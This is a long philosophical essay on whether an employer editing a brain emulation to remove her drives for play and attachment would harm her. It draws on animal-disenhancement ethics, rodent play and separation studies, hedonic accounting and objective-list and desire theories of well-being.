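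A firm could reward the accountant in the same way, with five minutes of cards at the end of each hour. That leaves her 55 minutes for invoices, so the firm gains if the prospect of a game makes her work more than about 9 per cent faster. It might not, since people respond differently from dogs to small rewards. But a firm that had removed her wish to play could not use the game as a reward, which matters more for copies that have no use for money.

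Breeders removed broodiness from hens but kept dogs' wish to play with people because they could still use the wish to play. Broodiness competes with laying, and farmers no longer needed it once they had incubators. Play also takes time from a dog's work, but a trainer can use it to motivate the dog to work. By the same reasoning, an employer might remove the accountant's attachment to her sister, which mostly takes time from her work, and keep or strengthen her liking for games with her team. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a dog handler has no better way to give a dog pleasure. An employer with the switch for reward centres that Alexander imagines could reward the accountant with pleasure directly, and would no longer need her wish to play as an incentive.

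### Blind hens

Breeders usually change animals for the producer's benefit. Some philosophers have asked whether we should also change farm animals for their own benefit, so that they suffer less from their living conditions. Devolder and Eggel (2019), in *No Pain, No Gain?*, credit the philosopher Paul Thompson with naming this "disenhancement". Thompson, in *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, includes eliminating behavioural drives as well as removing senses, so the term covers an edit to play or attachment.

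The standard example is a strain of hens that are blind because of a natural mutation. Sighted hens in large flocks often pull out each other's feathers and sometimes eat each other. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1985 study in which blind hens didn't do this. They also laid more eggs and ate less than sighted hens. If the blind hens were better off, someone who cares only about the hens' welfare seems to have a reason to prefer them. Yet Thompson reports that almost everyone he asks finds the idea horrendous.

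Later experiments with other blind strains were less favourable. Sandøe and colleagues report that blind adults spent less time in groups and were less likely to do the same things as the rest of the flock at the same time. Hens blind from hatching spent 8 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21 per cent for sighted hens. Some blind birds walked in circles or pecked at the air. In one experiment nearly 30 per cent of blind chicks died in their first two weeks, compared with 4 per cent of sighted ones. The sighted hens in the 1985 study may have suffered so much from pecking that the blind ones seemed to be doing well by comparison.

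Sandøe and colleagues think that blind hens probably still want company but have trouble finding and following it. If so, the mutation deprived them, because it removed a means of satisfying the drive for company but left the drive. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, found that blind chicks seemed less stressed by isolation than sighted ones. An editor could make the same mistake with the accountant by deleting her ability to recognise her sister's voice. Her sister's calls would no longer comfort her, but she might still wait for them.

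### Rollin's test

The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed a test for such changes in 1986. As Thompson summarises it in *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, altered animals should not suffer more or be more frustrated than traditionally bred animals. Rollin also saw nothing wrong with making animals less able to suffer from what people do to them. He used the Greek word telos for an animal's nature, and wrote that "telos is not sacred". He cared about the interests that an animal has because of its nature, and had no objection to changing that nature if the change made the animal happier and harmed nobody else.

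A turkey without the drive to brood would pass the test easily, since she would escape the frustration of the broody pen. Whether the accountant passes depends on the wording. Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, quotes a 1995 version that compares animals only "in terms of suffering". An accountant who had lost both her grief and all her pleasure in her sister's calls would pass that version. Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, says the altered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would otherwise be, and ideally better off. The accountant might fail this version, because losing that pleasure could make her worse off.

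Even the broader wording has a weakness, because the result depends on how the producer treats the unaltered stock. If a firm forbids the calls, an unedited accountant will be miserable, and the edit will look like an improvement even though the firm caused the misery.

### Pain without suffering

The best-known proposal for disenhancing livestock is the philosopher Adam Shriver's *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). Shriver argues that factory farming causes a great deal of needless suffering, that too few people will give up meat to end it, and that we should therefore replace the animals with ones that suffer less. He would still prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat.

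Shriver's proposal relies on a distinction between sensing a pain and minding it. People with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and patients on morphine report something similar. Shriver cites two genetic changes in mice that seem to partly separate sensing from minding. Mice without the enzymes AC1 and AC8 reacted to heat as quickly as normal mice, but licked a paw much less in the hours after it was injected with formalin, an irritant. Mice without the peptide P311 also reacted normally to heat, but didn't learn to avoid the place where they had received formalin.

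The same cortical damage that makes isolated infant macaques call less also makes mothers stop responding to the cries of their young, Shriver notes. He also mentions the distress of dairy cows, which lose their calves about once a year. A cow that didn't mind losing her calf might also neglect it, which would matter little on a dairy farm but a great deal where calves stay with their mothers.

### Which arguments apply to a social drive

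Shriver expects that animals which don't mind pain might bruise themselves more, because they would be slower to learn what to avoid. An emulated accountant who doesn't miss her sister would not face this risk. The case for removal is also weaker for attachment than for pain, because pain is mostly unpleasant, while attachment brings comfort as well as grief. Shriver's reasoning would support removing the grief, if an editor could do that separately, but not the comfort.

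Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, object that even unpleasant feelings make good things possible. They imagine Wilbur, a pig that can't feel anything unpleasant. People deeply enjoy being absorbed in a task that is neither so easy that it bores them nor so hard that it makes them anxious. Monsó and Hintze speculate that Wilbur could never have this experience, because he can't feel boredom or anxiety. *Animal Morality* adds that an animal unable to feel distress couldn't feel sympathy either, and that this would harm it even if it never suffered. These objections have less force against a narrow edit, because an accountant without attachments could still be bored, anxious or upset by a client's bad news. But the edit would remove close relationships directly, and Monsó and Hintze count social relationships among the things good in themselves.

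They accept that disenhanced animals would be better off than farm animals are now, but think we should improve the animals' surroundings instead. Some members of the public agree. One person asked in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology* to choose between blind chickens and the present system replied that "either approach is wrong". Devolder and Eggel, who defend disenhancing laboratory animals, compare it to giving methadone to heroin addicts, which reduces harm while the larger problem continues. That defence is weaker for an employer who controls an emulation's surroundings completely. A farmer needs land and buildings to give hens a better life, but a firm could let the accountant talk to her sister before it copied her, at almost no cost per copy.

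Another argument depends on whether the individual exists before the change. Sandøe and colleagues point out that a neutered cat has lost something it once had, while a hen from a blind strain never had sight to lose. Arguments from rights usually apply to individuals that already exist, so they give no special reason to object to breeding the hen. The accountant, like the cat, would lose something they already had. A firm that scanned someone who had never formed close attachments would be more like the breeder, and this objection would not apply.

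Thompson also describes a disagreement about whether an animal is worse off for lacking a drive. On one view, a need matters only if the animal experiences it, so a hen without the drive to brood lacks nothing. On the other, an animal without the drives typical of its species is worse off than one that has them. Animal evidence can't resolve this, because it is a dispute between theories of the good life. The philosopher John Hadley adds that disenhanced animals would still have some preferences, which we could be morally obliged to consider. An emulated accountant who wanted neither games nor company might still want to finish her work or avoid being deleted.

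Other critics object to the people making the change. Thompson suggests that the wrong may lie in the character of an industry that seems willing to do anything to protect its profits. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) objects to the domination involved and to the effect disenhancement would have on farmers' relationships with their animals, while *Making sense of animal disenhancement* rejects it because of the institutions that would use it. These objections apply at least as well to emulations. Shriver wants to spare animals pain, whereas an employer who removed play from an emulated accountant to get more invoices processed could not claim to be acting for the accountant's sake.

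In a 2020 article, Shriver argues that a producer who made animals more profitable in ways that reduced their welfare would gradually outcompete the rest, so he wants a version of Rollin's test in law. Fast-growing broiler chickens, which breeders produced without genetic engineering, show that productivity can rise while welfare falls. But Shriver's version still compares only suffering, and it allows a harmful change if another change makes up for it. An employer could delete the accountant's attachments and her love of games without breaking such a law, as long as she didn't suffer more than before.

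## How different edits would change what an emulation feels

Whether the accountant would suffer more or less than before depends on which edit the firm made. An employer who talks of removing play and attachment could mean any of four edits, and each would change her day differently. Suppose a copy of her runs for years, and on an ordinary day she plays cards with her colleagues at one o'clock and talks to her sister at six.

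### One day, four ways

Suppose the firm leaves her mind alone but bans the cards and blocks the calls. She keeps her drives but can never satisfy them. She spends her break at her desk and catches herself reading invoice numbers as poker hands. From half past five she listens for the phone, though she knows it won't ring, and reads the same page of a ledger three times.

If the firm has deleted both the drives and the pleasure, she turns down the card game, answers her sister's questions politely and goes back to work. She hasn't felt bothered about cards or her sister all day, and she hasn't looked forward to either.

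A gentler edit would delete only the distress of separation. She would still laugh over the cards and, if a brain can keep the comfort without the distress, still be delighted to hear her sister's voice. But she wouldn't mind if her sister didn't call. If her sister died, she would understand that the calls were over and might think it a pity.

The firm could also delete the pleasure but leave the drives. She would get to the card table before anyone else, win a hand, feel nothing, and ask for another game. She would phone her sister at six, get no comfort from it, and phone again at seven.

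### Wanting a game without enjoying it

Few firms would order that last edit on purpose, because the accountant would still spend the time and get nothing for it. But a firm might delete her enjoyment of cards in the hope that her interest would fade, and it might not. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* notes that most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. If so, people whose dopamine systems had become more reactive through drug use should enjoy their drugs more and be able to take less, which isn't what happens in addiction. Experiments on how animals react to tastes then led to a distinction between wanting a reward and liking it.

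Wanting can rise or fall without a matching change in liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that stimulating the dopamine system can increase wanting without increasing liking. People who took drugs that block dopamine receptors rated food, cocaine or heroin as pleasant as before but wanted less of it. The review treats these splits as exceptions, because wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is. It attributes most of them to some interference with the brain, and an edit would be interference of this kind.

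Blocking opioids probably wouldn't separate wanting to play from enjoying it. In *Opioid modulation of social play reward in juvenile rats*, Achterberg, van Swieten and colleagues let young rats press a lever to earn a minute with a playmate. The number of presses required rose after each visit, from one to two, four, six and so on. Rats given naloxone, which blocks opioids, gave up sooner. In a separate test, rats on the drug did not come to prefer the place where they had played. The drug seems to have reduced both the wish to play and the pleasure of playing. To leave the accountant wanting games she couldn't enjoy, an editor might have to weaken her opioid signals while keeping her dopamine response high.

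A firm might find such a worker useful. Dog handlers reward an hour of searching with a short game, and a copy of the accountant might work just as hard for a game she wouldn't enjoy. A long-lived copy would probably learn that the games were no fun and stop working for them, but a copy that the firm restarts every hour from the same file would never have time to.

### What deprivation experiments can tell an editor

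A deprivation experiment compares animals that have the same drives but different opportunities to act on them. An accountant whose firm bans cards and calls is in the deprived animals' position, so the results apply to her fairly directly, allowing for the difference in species. *Effects of short-term isolation on social behaviors in prairie voles* summarises research in which voles separated from their cage-mates explored less and showed signs of helplessness and loss of pleasure. If people react similarly, losing contact with her sister could eventually spoil the accountant's enjoyment of a good lunch. *Cats just want to have fun* reports signs of stress, frustration or unease in cats that had gone without play.

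Remembering better times may make deprivation worse. St John Wallis and colleagues describe laboratory mice that spent half an hour in a playpen three times a week. The mice became less aggressive and less anxious, but back in their ordinary cages they made more of the repetitive, pointless movements that often indicate poor welfare, possibly because of the contrast with the playpen. In Alexander's arrangement, every copy starts work with fresh memories of a holiday, which could make the work harder to bear.

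Deleting the drive changes the accountant herself rather than her opportunities, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about its effects. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes is miserable, but that doesn't mean someone who has never smoked is. Similarly, a rat's suffering without a playmate is evidence that it needs play, but not that a rat without the need would suffer. Deprivation studies are still some evidence of how much pain an edit would prevent, and of how the accountant might feel if the edit only half worked.

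A more relevant comparison would put animals with different needs for company in the same situation. Shapiro and Insel (1990), in *Infant's Response to Social Separation Reflects Adult Differences in Affiliative Behavior*, did this with the pups of two closely related vole species. Unlike prairie voles, montane voles don't share nests as adults. The researchers put each pup alone in a glass container for five minutes and counted its calls. At eight to ten days old, prairie vole pups averaged about 600 calls, while montane vole pups averaged 16 and most made no sound.

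The montane pups called when the researchers briefly held them up by the tail, and they produced plenty of stress hormone after breathing an anaesthetic vapour. But half an hour alone barely raised the hormone in montane pups four to six days old and didn't raise it in older ones, while in prairie vole pups it rose four- to sixfold. Montane pups raised by prairie vole foster parents didn't call much more, so the amount of care they were used to can't explain the difference. Shapiro and Insel concluded that isolation distresses montane voles less.

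This is probably the best evidence that solitude isn't painful in itself, at least for a young vole. It is a limited model of the accountant, because neither species called much by two weeks of age, and because a montane vole never had the stronger need, whereas the accountant would lose hers in middle age.

The evidence from adult voles is much weaker. Stowe, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Species differences in anxiety-related responses in male prairie and meadow voles*, kept males alone for two weeks and then put them in a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones. Isolation made prairie voles enter the open arms more often, but didn't change the behaviour of meadow voles, which are less social. Entering the open arms more often would suggest less anxiety in laboratory rats, but it may not in wild species. Isolation didn't change stress hormone levels in either species. After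 the maze, isolated meadow voles had more activity in several brain regions than controls that hadn't been in it, so they may have been more affected than their behaviour showed.

### A ledger of pleasure and pain

Hedonism makes the accountant's days easy to compare, because on that view only her feelings count. Many animal scientists reason similarly. St John Wallis and colleagues use a definition of welfare as the balance of good and bad feelings over whatever period one cares about.

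The table compares two copies of the accountant. One has colleagues and a daily call, while the other works long hours alone and hears from nobody. We score the strength of each feeling from −10 to +10 and multiply it by the hours it lasts. The scores are invented, and they leave out anything the edit wouldn't affect.

| Feeling | Copy with company | Isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Playing cards | ½ hour at +6 = +3 | 0 |
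| Talking to her sister | ½ hour at +6 = +3 | 0 |
| Chatting with colleagues | 1 hour at +2 = +2 | 0 |
| Thinking fondly of her sister | ½ hour at +2 = +1 | ½ hour at +2 = +1 |
| Wishing for a game | 0 | 3 hours at −1 = −3 |
| Missing her sister | 2 hours at −1 = −2 | 6 hours at −2 = −12 |
| Worrying about her sister | ½ hour at −2 = −1 | ½ hour at −2 = −1 |
| **Total before the edit** | **+6** | **−15** |
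| **Total after the edit** | **+1** | **0** |

Deleting both drives and their pleasures cancels every line. The copy with company also gets back the two hours she spent on cards, chat and the call. If she spends them on accounts, which she enjoys slightly (+0.5 an hour), she gains one point, which leaves her with an overall loss of five points a day. The isolated copy loses a few fond thoughts, but also nine and a half hours of loneliness, longing and worry, so she gains 15 points a day. The two copies began as the same person and had the same edit, but it affected them differently because their lives were different.

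If the firm deleted only the pains from the copy with company, she would have nine points, though she might lose some over time if she stopped phoning her sister. If it deleted only the pleasures, she would have minus three and would still spend two hours a day looking for them.

Bereavement could change the result. If the accountant's sister died and she spent eight hours a day in grief at −5, a month of it would total −1,200 points, which would take 240 ordinary days at five points a day to offset. A copy who runs for decades could still be better off unedited, but one whom the firm deletes soon after the death might not be.

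The edit raises the isolated copy from −15 to zero, but letting her work with colleagues and have a daily call would raise her to +6. On these figures, the edit is the better choice only if the firm would keep her isolated either way.

### How good play feels to a rat

Real scores would require measuring how much pleasure play brings. One common method uses a box with two compartments that look and feel different. A young rat plays with a partner in one and spends the same amount of time alone in the other. After several days, it can move freely between them. In *β-Adrenoreceptor Stimulation Mediates Reconsolidation of Social Reward-Related Memories*, Achterberg, Trezza and Vanderschuren (2012) found that rats spent more of a 15-minute test in the compartment where they had played than in the other.

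This suggests that the rats had enjoyed themselves, but the alternative was being alone. In the opioid study, which used the same kind of box, the rats also lived alone between sessions to make them keener on company. Some of the preference may therefore reflect relief from loneliness, which an accountant who never gets lonely wouldn't need. The method also depends on memory. In the 2012 experiments, some rats received propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, around the time they were remembering the compartment. A day later they no longer preferred it, and one more play session there didn't bring the preference back. Yet these rats had presumably enjoyed the original games as much as the others had.

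Tickling gives researchers more control because a person can do it for a set time. According to *Rat tickling*, a systematic review, 15 of 16 controlled experiments that counted high-pitched chirps found more of them in tickled rats. Results for the lower-pitched calls associated with distress were mixed.

*Laughing Rats Are Optimistic* (Rygula, Pluta and Popik, 2012) tested whether tickling also changes how rats judge an uncertain situation. The researchers taught 26 rats to press one lever for sugar water when they heard a certain tone, and another lever to avoid a shock when they heard a second tone. Then they played a tone between the two. A rat that pressed the sugar water lever was treating the ambiguous tone as a signal for sugar water.

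Tickling made no reliable difference to the rats' optimism overall. When the researchers divided the rats by how much they chirped, the 13 that chirped most were more optimistic after tickling than after being held still, but the other 13 were not. The paper's title fits the first group, but the other half seem to have benefited little from tickling.

Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, came closer to measuring an amount of pleasure. Sixteen rats learned to dig for food in two materials, one after 30 seconds of tickling and the other after a control procedure. The food was the same, but when given a choice, the rats tended to dig in the material they associated with tickling. The more a rat had chirped, the stronger its preference (a correlation of 0.89). Some rats showed little sign of liking the tickling.

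The variation matters when adding up an edit's gains and losses, since an accountant who enjoys cards as little as some rats enjoy tickling would lose little if the firm deleted her liking for cards. But even if we could measure a rat's pleasure well, we wouldn't know how many minutes of play make up for an hour of loneliness. Whether the total is positive or negative can depend on that exchange rate, which none of these experiments measured.

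### Play as a sign of welfare

If animals play when they feel well, an inspector might judge an emulation's wellbeing by how much she plays. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* says play usually occurs only when an animal has met its other needs. *Sociality and Wild Animal Welfare* cites the argument that play is usually the first behaviour to disappear when an animal is stressed, hungry or ill.

Both also give reasons for caution. Play can increase after stress or deprivation, and some animals may use it to cope. Some individuals are also more playful than others for reasons unrelated to welfare. *Play in Elephants* found that captive calves played a great deal, and took this as a sign that they weren't hungry, too hot or in danger. But it warns that play alone doesn't demonstrate good welfare, and that the absence of play is more informative.

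An inspector could not judge how an edited emulation feels from the absence of play. An unedited accountant who stops joining the card game may be exhausted or unhappy, and her colleagues might ask what is wrong. An accountant whose drive to play has been removed never joins, whether she is content or exhausted, so the inspector would have to rely on other signs, such as her sleep or what she says when nobody from the firm is listening.

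### Life satisfaction and SADNESS

People can at least say how satisfied they are. Davis and Montag (2024), in *Jaak Panksepp's primary emotions are associated with Diener's global life satisfaction*, asked 763 adults to complete a five-item questionnaire on life satisfaction and a longer one based on six of Panksepp's emotional systems. The longer questionnaire uses the name SADNESS for what he called PANIC/GRIEF. Correlations with life satisfaction, after adjusting for gender, were as follows:

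| Scale | 425 native English speakers | 338 other fluent speakers |
|---|---|---|
| FEAR | −0.51 | −0.45 |
| SADNESS | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| ANGER | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| SEEKING | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| PLAY | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| CARE | 0.12 | 0.19 |

An employer might read this as support for an edit that removed distress and kept play, but might be disappointed by an edit that removed both. If the correlations were purely causal, lowering someone's SADNESS score by one standard deviation would raise her satisfaction by about 0.4 standard deviations, and lowering her PLAY score by the same amount would reduce it by about 0.3, leaving little net gain. FEAR had the strongest correlation with satisfaction in both groups, so a firm that only wanted contented workers might do better to reduce worry first.

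But correlations like these can't establish what an edit would do. Davis and Montag measured everything at once, and a satisfying life may make people less sad as well as the reverse. After they allowed for the other scales, PLAY explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in life satisfaction among native speakers, and it just missed their threshold for inclusion in the other group. The participants came from a website that offered them feedback on their emotional scores, so they may not be typical. Some of the questions also overlap. Among native speakers, the statement "I often feel lonely" correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (−0.52) than the whole SADNESS scale, but someone who feels lonely that day is likely to give gloomy answers to both questionnaires.

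Applying the results to an edited emulation raises another problem. Davis and Montag suggest that a low SADNESS score indicates more than an absence of pain, because they think the system also produces comfort and confidence when it responds to company. A woman with a low score may therefore have close relationships that are going well. If the firm had deleted the accountant's system, she would also score low, but she would have none of this comfort. Presumably nobody in the study lacked the system altogether, so we can't learn from it how satisfied such a person would be.

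Some of the pain that an edit could remove may be extreme. Davis and Montag describe a trial by Yoram Yovell, Panksepp and others in which very low doses of buprenorphine, an opioid, reduced suicidal thoughts over four weeks. The researchers had predicted this because they thought suicidal despair resembles separation distress. If they are right, an emulation in such despair could gain far more from an edit than an average score would suggest.

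A firm could run a much better study than any of these by starting an edited and an unedited copy from the same file, giving them the same job, and asking each one every hour for a year how she felt. This would rule out differences in upbringing or temperament as explanations. It still might not settle the matter, because the edited copy could come to rate as a seven the same feelings she would once have rated a four.

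### When nothing feels wrong

Even people who care only about feelings have a serious reason to object to painless removal. Mota-Rojas and colleagues call emotional pain an "alarm system" through which an animal notices that it has lost a companion and tries to get back. Coria-Avila, Pfaus and colleagues (2022), in *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare*, describe a similar idea of Panksepp's, that feelings signal likely gains and losses in an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. A firm that shuts the accountant away for years and then deletes her loneliness removes the signal that her conditions are bad without improving them. Similarly, a person who lost her sense of thirst would feel fine until she collapsed from dehydration.

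The signal also gets people to act. A lonely accountant might complain, refuse to work or ask for a transfer, and her sister might hear the strain in her voice and make trouble for the firm. After the edit nobody has a reason to object, so the firm can lengthen her hours and make her surroundings barer, and the 15 points she gained would then look like the firm's reward for treating her badly.

An emulation's wish for a game or a chat may be what makes her stop working before she is exhausted. If an editor removed her drives to play and form attachments, exhaustion would still feel bad. If a supervisor bullied her, she would still be better off with a friend who noticed. The editor would need to make sure that she could still tell when she was tired or afraid, and that someone would listen if she said so.

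But thirst warns of a lack of water, which harms the body whether or not anyone feels thirsty. Loneliness may have given our ancestors a similar warning, since being alone was dangerous for them, but it isn't dangerous for an emulation on well-maintained hardware. On a hedonist view, her solitude was bad for her because it hurt and kept her from the pleasures of company. After the edit, it doesn't hurt, and company would give her no pleasure. The firm may have wronged her by making the edit, especially if it could have let her sister call instead. But being alone is no longer bad for her, just as a day without cigarettes isn't bad for someone who has never smoked.

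## Whether play and attachment are good apart from how they feel

The comparison with cigarettes settles the question only if feelings are all that matter. Suppose the firm has deleted the accountant's drives for play and attachment, along with the pleasures they brought, and her sister tells her she has lost something. The accountant agrees that she used to look forward to their calls, but she feels fine and asks what is missing. If her new life contains as much pleasure as the old one, a hedonist has to say nothing is missing. An objective list theorist can say that play and her love for her sister were good for her, and still would be, whether or not she wants them back.

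### The argument from a list

The argument that she has lost something has four premises.

1. Some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.
2. Play and close attachments are among these things.
3. The capacity for them matters, as well as the occasions on which she uses it.
4. What was good for the accountant before the edit is still good for her afterwards.

If all four hold, the edit leaves her worse off in at least one respect, even if she never has another bad moment.

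A common argument for the first premise is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would stimulate a person's brain to give her the pleasure of any activity she liked. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), Thomas Hurka argues that life on the machine would be less than ideal, largely because people on it have false beliefs about their surroundings and never achieve anything, even if they think they are curing cancer.

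Unlike someone in the machine, the edited accountant knows what she does all day, knows she no longer loves her sister, and really does balance the books. Hurka also thinks achievements are worth more when they build on one another. In his illustrative scoring, each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals score 7. An audit that depends on two checks, each of which depends on two smaller ones, also involves seven goals but scores 17. An accountant who spent the hours she used to spend playing cards on a hard audit might therefore achieve more. The machine example supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that play or attachment belongs on the list.

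### Why these items

Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities closely matches what the accountant loses. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) names ten capabilities, or things a person is able to do or be, that a decent society must secure for everyone up to some threshold. One is the ability "to love those who love and care for us, to grieve at their absence". Another is affiliation, which includes living with other people and showing concern for them. A third is the ability to laugh, play and enjoy recreation. Because Nussbaum includes grief, her list counts even against the gentle edit that removes only the distress of separation, which came out best when only pleasure and pain were counted. She also denies that having more of one capability can make up for lacking another, so better health or more property wouldn't compensate the accountant.

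The legal philosopher John Finnis has a shorter list: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion (Tollefsen 2020, *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*). Bostrom's examples of what people value for its own sake, such as games and friendship, overlap with both lists.

Nussbaum doesn't put something on her list just because it is part of human nature. Nobody pities a child whose upbringing stifled an inborn capacity for cruelty, or one who never learned to whistle Yankee Doodle while standing on her head. Each item therefore needs its own defence. For play, Nussbaum starts with women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework, which leaves them little chance of friendship, politics or good health. That is a strong argument against exhausting people, but the firm could give an edited accountant plenty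 of rest. Nussbaum adds that play is part of what makes a human life worthwhile, and not merely a means to it. The argument depends on this claim, but she does little more than state it.

Finnis and his followers think the basic goods need no proof. According to NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, practical reason can grasp them as self-evidently desirable. Each of us can see the point of doing something for its own sake. The edited accountant can't, at least where cards are concerned. Finnis could compare her to someone who has gone deaf and forgotten what was good about music. Her indifference would then be no evidence against the value of play. An employer could reply that play seems obviously worthwhile to us only because we have a drive to play. But people also have a drive to find things out, so the same argument would count against knowledge. An employer who relies on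 it would have to reject lists of basic goods altogether, not just remove play and attachment because they take time from work.

In 2011 Finnis also redefined the good of play as excellence in performance for its own sake, "whether in 'work' or 'play'", which helps the employer's case. Tollefsen defends the change with the example of a cabinet maker, who builds a cupboard because someone needs one but can also care about building it beautifully. The accountant could care about her ledgers in the same way. If an editor removed her interest in cards but left her pride in well-kept ledgers, she might still have the good that Finnis means. Friendship has no such substitute, because in the central case each friend wants the other's good, and she can't want a ledger's good.

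### Games in Utopia

Bernard Suits defends games by asking what people would still have reason to do if they needed nothing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that stop her from carrying it there, because without them there would be no golf. Suits imagines a Utopia with no scarcity of any kind. Nobody has a reason to farm or do research, since machines supply all the food and answers. But people can still set themselves challenges. One Utopian takes up carpentry although he could order a house by telepathy, so his carpentry is a game. Suits concludes that games would be the only activity worth doing in Utopia.

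Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, point out that Suits's definitions rule out playing games there. Suits says that a game's rules must forbid the most efficient way of reaching a goal, and that a method is inefficient only if it uses more of some limited resource than necessary. In Utopia no resource is limited, so no rule could make anything inefficient. But a hole-in-one would still be difficult, so Erspamer and Ridge suggest borrowing an amendment from Hurka, who thinks players accept the rules because the rules make the activity difficult.

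With this amendment, Suits's argument supports play but not attachment, because he thinks love and friendship would disappear from Utopia too. Hurka admires Suits's definition of games but doesn't accept that they are the highest good. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge, 2021) concludes more modestly that games are an unusually resilient source of value because they stay worthwhile when nobody needs to work.

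This could matter to the accountant if the firm stopped needing her and retired a long-lived copy to a comfortable virtual house. An unedited copy could play cards there for years, while an edited one would have no invoices to process and no interest in games. The edited copy might invent companies and balance their books for the challenge, but by Suits's definition that would be a game, so the edit would have failed to remove part of what he valued.

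Ridge also separates playing a game from playing in the ordinary sense. A bored footballer who turns up only for the money plays a game without playing. The edited accountant could enter a chess tournament if the firm paid her to, and Hurka would count a win as an achievement. John Tasioulas, Hurka's opponent in the debate, doubts that difficulty is worth anything by itself. He imagines Joe, who spends twelve hours a day counting blades of grass and gets extremely good at it. Tasioulas thinks Joe has achieved nothing of value, because skill at something difficult is worth having only if the activity is worthwhile in some other way. In games, play usually supplies this other value. Checking invoices is useful, so the accountant's skill at it is worthwhile even without play.

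### A capacity nobody uses

A copy who checks invoices for an hour and then ends would never play cards or speak to her sister anyway, so an employer might ask what she loses if the firm deletes her ability to do either. Nussbaum explains why abilities matter with Sen's example of a fasting person and a starving person, who eat equally little, though the fasting person could eat. She thinks this freedom is valuable in itself, but allows that capabilities would be pointless if people slept through their whole lives and never used any.

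The one-hour copy is closer to the starving person. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let the person use those abilities. If the firm allows no games, the copy has the internal capability to play but not the combined one. Deleting her interest in cards then takes away no freedom she had, but it makes the loss harder to reverse, because changing the firm's rules would no longer be enough to let her play.

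Unlike play, attachment doesn't require a person to do anything. The accountant loves her sister even while checking invoices or sleeping. If loving someone is good in itself, even a one-hour copy has this good for the whole hour, and the edit would take it away. So for very short-lived copies, the argument from lists is stronger against deleting attachment than against deleting play.

### Wanting neither cards nor calls

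Desire theories give the employer a simple defence, because an accountant who wants neither games nor friends lacks nothing by having neither.

Philosophers who distrust this reasoning often start with preferences that people have adapted to bad conditions. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen has argued that people who have been poor or powerless all their lives may learn to want very little, so a survey of their satisfaction would hide how badly off they are. For similar reasons, Nussbaum refuses to base her list on existing preferences. The edited accountant's contentment looks even less trustworthy than the fox's, because a firm that profits from it installed it directly.

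But the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, while the accountant could still have a long talk with her sister, who calls every evening. A desire also isn't defective just because somebody else caused it. The accountant's love for her sister came from evolution and her parents, without her consent. If a doctor secretly cured a smoker of her craving, the doctor would have wronged her, but we wouldn't call her new indifference to cigarettes a mistake.

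Donald Bruckner suggests a better test in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), which is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The edited accountant may well pass. Asked whether she would like her old feelings back, she might say that they took up a lot of time and that she gets on well without them. But the day before the edit, she would have refused it just as firmly, so each version endorses the desires she has when the firm asks. The firm could restore her feelings for a week and ask again, when she would remember both conditions, but she would then be answering with her love for her sister restored.

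A desire theorist can break the tie by counting past desires. Before the edit, the accountant wanted to go on loving her sister for the rest of her life, and the edit frustrated that wish. Many people think we can act against someone's interests by ignoring what she wanted before she died or lost her memory. But people outgrow wishes, and a woman who wanted at six to be a ballerina isn't worse off at 40 for being an accountant. The accountant's past wish probably counts for more because the edit removed it, rather than experience or reflection. That gives the firm a reason not to make the edit, but it doesn't show that her days are worse afterward.

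Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that challenges the view that only present desires count. Someone gets you addicted to a drug that gives you no pleasure, then supplies it free for life. You wake every morning with a strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction has made you better off. An employer could do the same to the accountant by giving her a strong desire to process invoices and an endless supply of them. Most people would rather not have that life, which suggests that it matters which desires a person has, as well as how many she satisfies.

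### Contented solitary lives

Nussbaum would not object to a lighthouse keeper who could make friends but prefers not to, since the keeper is like a person who is fasting but could eat. A harder case is someone who has never been attached to anyone and has never wanted to be. She gardens, reads and solves chess problems, and says she is happy. It seems presumptuous to tell her that she is missing something important.

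Someone who believes in a list of goods can accept that the solitary woman lacks one of them and still say that she may have so much knowledge, beauty and achievement that her life goes better than most. The employer can say the same of the edited accountant, but with less justification. The solitary woman has had decades to fill her life with things that suit her, while the accountant has spent hers on a sister and a circle of friends, and the edit takes away the point of this without replacing it.

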